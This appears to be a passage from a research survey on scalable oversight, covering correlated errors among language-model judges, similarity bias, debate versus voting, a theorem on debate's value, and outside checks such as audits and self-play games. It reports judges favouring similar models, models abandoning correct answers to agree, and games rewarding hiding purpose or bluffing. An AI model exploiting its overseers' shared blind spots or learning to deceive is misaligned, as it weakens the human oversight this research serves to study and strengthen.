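Developers often use a different model as the judge or as another voter to get an independent judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

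On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had neither in common. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts many models for the same reason it attracts people. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between overlap and accuracy. But a consensus label built from these models' answers would also be marked wrong under the same key.

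Shared errors can make a judge accept many more wrong answers. Suppose a judge answers each question itself, accepts any answer that matches its own, and is wrong on half the questions the policy gets wrong. If both models choose at random among three wrong options when they err, the judge accepts about 17% of the policy's wrong answers. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 30%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrating more accurate ones.

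Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what independent models would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

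Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

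Similarity also affects training. A stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels gained more when the two made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These measurements cover models from 2025 and earlier, so current figures may differ, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer models' mistakes to be more independent.

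Wilson and colleagues' result does not conflict with this because they studied a different kind of sharing. Two models can make the same mistake on every question while the mistakes on different questions push training in unrelated directions. Checking against a second model then won't reveal the wrong labels, but training can still succeed despite them. The danger is a mistake that the models share and that follows the same rule across questions, such as a preference for long answers or a widespread misconception.

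### Does talking add anything to voting?

Copies of a model that exchange arguments might correct mistakes that a vote would preserve. Samanta and colleagues got better labels this way in MACA, mostly on mathematics. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion in ten groups of three models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of these groups.

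| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the losses of 7 to 12 points aren't. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, which they attribute to a tendency to agree rather than challenge a flawed argument.

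Discussion did best on GSM8K, where a reader can check each step of a solution. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". The models can't settle by arguing which of these the question's writer had in mind, so the discussion mostly measures which model concedes.

The instructions also mattered. Wynn and colleagues' prompt presented the other solutions as "additional advice", which encourages a model to follow them. Srivastava and colleagues more than halved the rate of switches from right to wrong answers by telling each copy to look for errors. Reply length may explain some of the contrast with MACA. The limit here was 2,048 tokens, whereas MACA's 256-token limit cut off many first answers, and the discussion gave the copies another chance to finish.

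The tone of a discussion can also change greatly without changing the participants' conclusions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in both same-model and mixed groups, 92 to 97% of the models' final choices matched their initial ones.

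These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their positions. It does show that expressed agreement is a poor reward, since a friendlier tone raises it without changing those positions. A program that scores consensus should instead compare the positions recorded before and after the discussion.

### The knowledge-divergence theorem

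In a debate, the judge decides by weighing arguments rather than by counting votes. But if both debaters are copies of one model, it isn't obvious what either could add. Young (2026) gives a mathematical answer in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*.

Young represents outputs as points in a space with many dimensions. A fixed direction in the space stands for what the written principles reward, and each model's knowledge limits it to part of the space. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let η measure how much of the rewarded direction the other model's knowledge adds. The added part is at right angles to what the stronger model already covers, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best score with pooled knowledge is √(K² + η²), and

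advantage of debate = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8 and η is 0.1, debate adds only 0.006. Doubling η to 0.2 roughly quadruples the advantage, to 0.025, and an η of 0.6 raises it to 0.2. Debate can therefore help a lot when the models are very different, but it adds almost nothing when they differ only slightly. In Young's theory, two copies with the same weights have an η of zero, so their debate can do no better than one model trained on its own judgments. This is a drawback of sharing weights, which Irving and colleagues had presented as an easy way to make the debaters equally strong.

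Young's theorem assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly, so debate can help only by making better outputs available. This assumption explains why the result appears to contradict the gains that Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues got by training copies of one model to debate. In both experiments, the judge's accuracy was the limitation. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. In some of their debates, Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The critic knew nothing that the proposer didn't, but it could still direct the judge to a line worth checking.

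So the gap that matters in these experiments is between the debaters and the judge, which fits the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed for critics.

Copies with the same knowledge also find different things on different attempts. If a copy notices a certain flaw 30% of the time, at least one of four independent critics will notice it 76% of the time. Young assumes that both debaters already play optimally, which leaves out the benefit of repeated search. Repeated search still can't help if the model believes something false, because no copy will object to it, and the theorem is most convincing as a warning about this case.

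Different knowledge isn't always enough either. Young describes a game in which the best answer requires both debaters to share what they know. Suppose the answer scores 10 if both share, 7 if both play safe and 2 if only one shares, and each debater gets a bonus for playing safe. With a bonus of 2, both share. With a bonus of 4, the debater who moves first can get 11 by playing safe but only 10 by sharing, so both play safe and the answer scores 7. Debate between different models can therefore fail if the reward for winning is too large.

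Jiang and colleagues got better verdicts when two different models worked together than when they debated, which fits this prediction. But they didn't vary the reward for winning, and their weakest judges may have been unable to follow the debates. The theorem also treats the principles as a single direction. Young acknowledges that a single direction can't represent a real set of principles, such as being helpful, harmless and honest, because it combines several requirements and thresholds.

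### Anchors outside the models

If every copy of the model holds the same false belief, the correction has to come from outside the copies. Several outside checks are possible, but each tests for something narrower than truth.

| Anchor | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, test program or proof checker | The output matches the answer, passes the tests or proves the formal statement | Whether the answer, tests or statement express what the user wanted |
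| Human audit | The auditors accept the labels they checked | Mistakes the auditors share with the model or can't see |
| Private evidence | A quoted passage is really in the source | Whether the source is true and the passage is representative |
| Game with fixed rules | Who won | Whether the winning skill is honest or useful elsewhere |

Checkers are the most reliable of these where they exist. A small number of checked answers can also supervise a much larger set. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, used about 170 DAPO problems to decide when to stop. That wouldn't be enough problems to compare two similar methods, because a score of 70% on 170 problems has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

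A human audit should concentrate on labels where the copies were unanimous, because a program can find disagreements but can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct consensus. If people check 100 randomly chosen unanimous labels and find no mistakes, the error rate among such labels is probably below 3%. This assumes that the auditors can recognise a mistake, which is least likely on the hardest questions.

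Debate may help auditors tell whether the signal tracks truth or shared belief. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, and that those who began with little confidence benefited more. They also recorded each judge's belief before the debate. Without that record, an audit can't distinguish what judges learned from the debate from what they already knew.

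Private evidence works because the debaters have a document that the judge lacks, and a program can check whether a quotation appears in it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate helped people judge answers in this situation. The debaters' only advantage was access to the text, so the result may not carry over to gaps in scientific knowledge or reasoning skill. They could also leave out important passages. Qian, summarizing earlier research, notes that debate beat direct question answering when the debaters had a source article that the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results on tasks without this advantage.

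Games don't need a judge, because the rules decide who wins. In SPAG, a self-play method from 2024, one copy of a model knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it without noticing. The other copy wins by working out the word. SPIRAL (2026) uses tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. Both report better results on reasoning tests that weren't part of the games.

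The copies can't win these games by agreeing on a false belief about the rules, because a program enforces them. But winning doesn't show that a player has learned good habits. A player wins the word game by hiding its purpose and often wins at poker by bluffing, and developers don't want an assistant to do either. The evidence that the training is useful comes from the separate reasoning tests, which have known answers. Developers would also need honesty tests to find out whether the policy had learned to deceive.

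### Questions of value

Suppose a user asks whether to report a close friend's tax fraud. A developer might find that 60% of people and 95 out of 100 copies of a model say yes. Neither figure shows whether reporting the friend is right. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers, and no checker could supply one.

A developer can still measure human endorsement, but the result depends on who answers and how much they know. It can also differ from the truth when a true answer exists. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studies claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which people hold strong beliefs. Those claims are factual, so researchers can test whether a debate moves people toward the truth. If a debate changed people's views about the friend, researchers would have no answer key to distinguish better understanding from effective persuasion.

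Agreement among models measures neither truth nor what people endorse. Young's theory suggests that when several answers satisfy the principles equally well, copies of a model with the same knowledge choose among them in proportion to how likely the original model already was to give each one. Their agreement then mostly reflects what was common in the model's training.

Majority-vote training would exaggerate even that. A model that says yes 55% of the time would learn to say it almost always, although nothing in the training had shown that yes was the better answer. This wouldn't count as a loss of accuracy, so a test with known answers wouldn't detect it.

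A developer can often separate the factual part of such a question from the rest. Someone can check whether tax authorities protect informants, but not whether loyalty to a friend outweighs the duty to report, so the label for the second question has to come from people, with a record of who they were and how they divided. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, a training target of 0.6 preserves the disagreement, while a consensus label would turn it into a unanimous yes.
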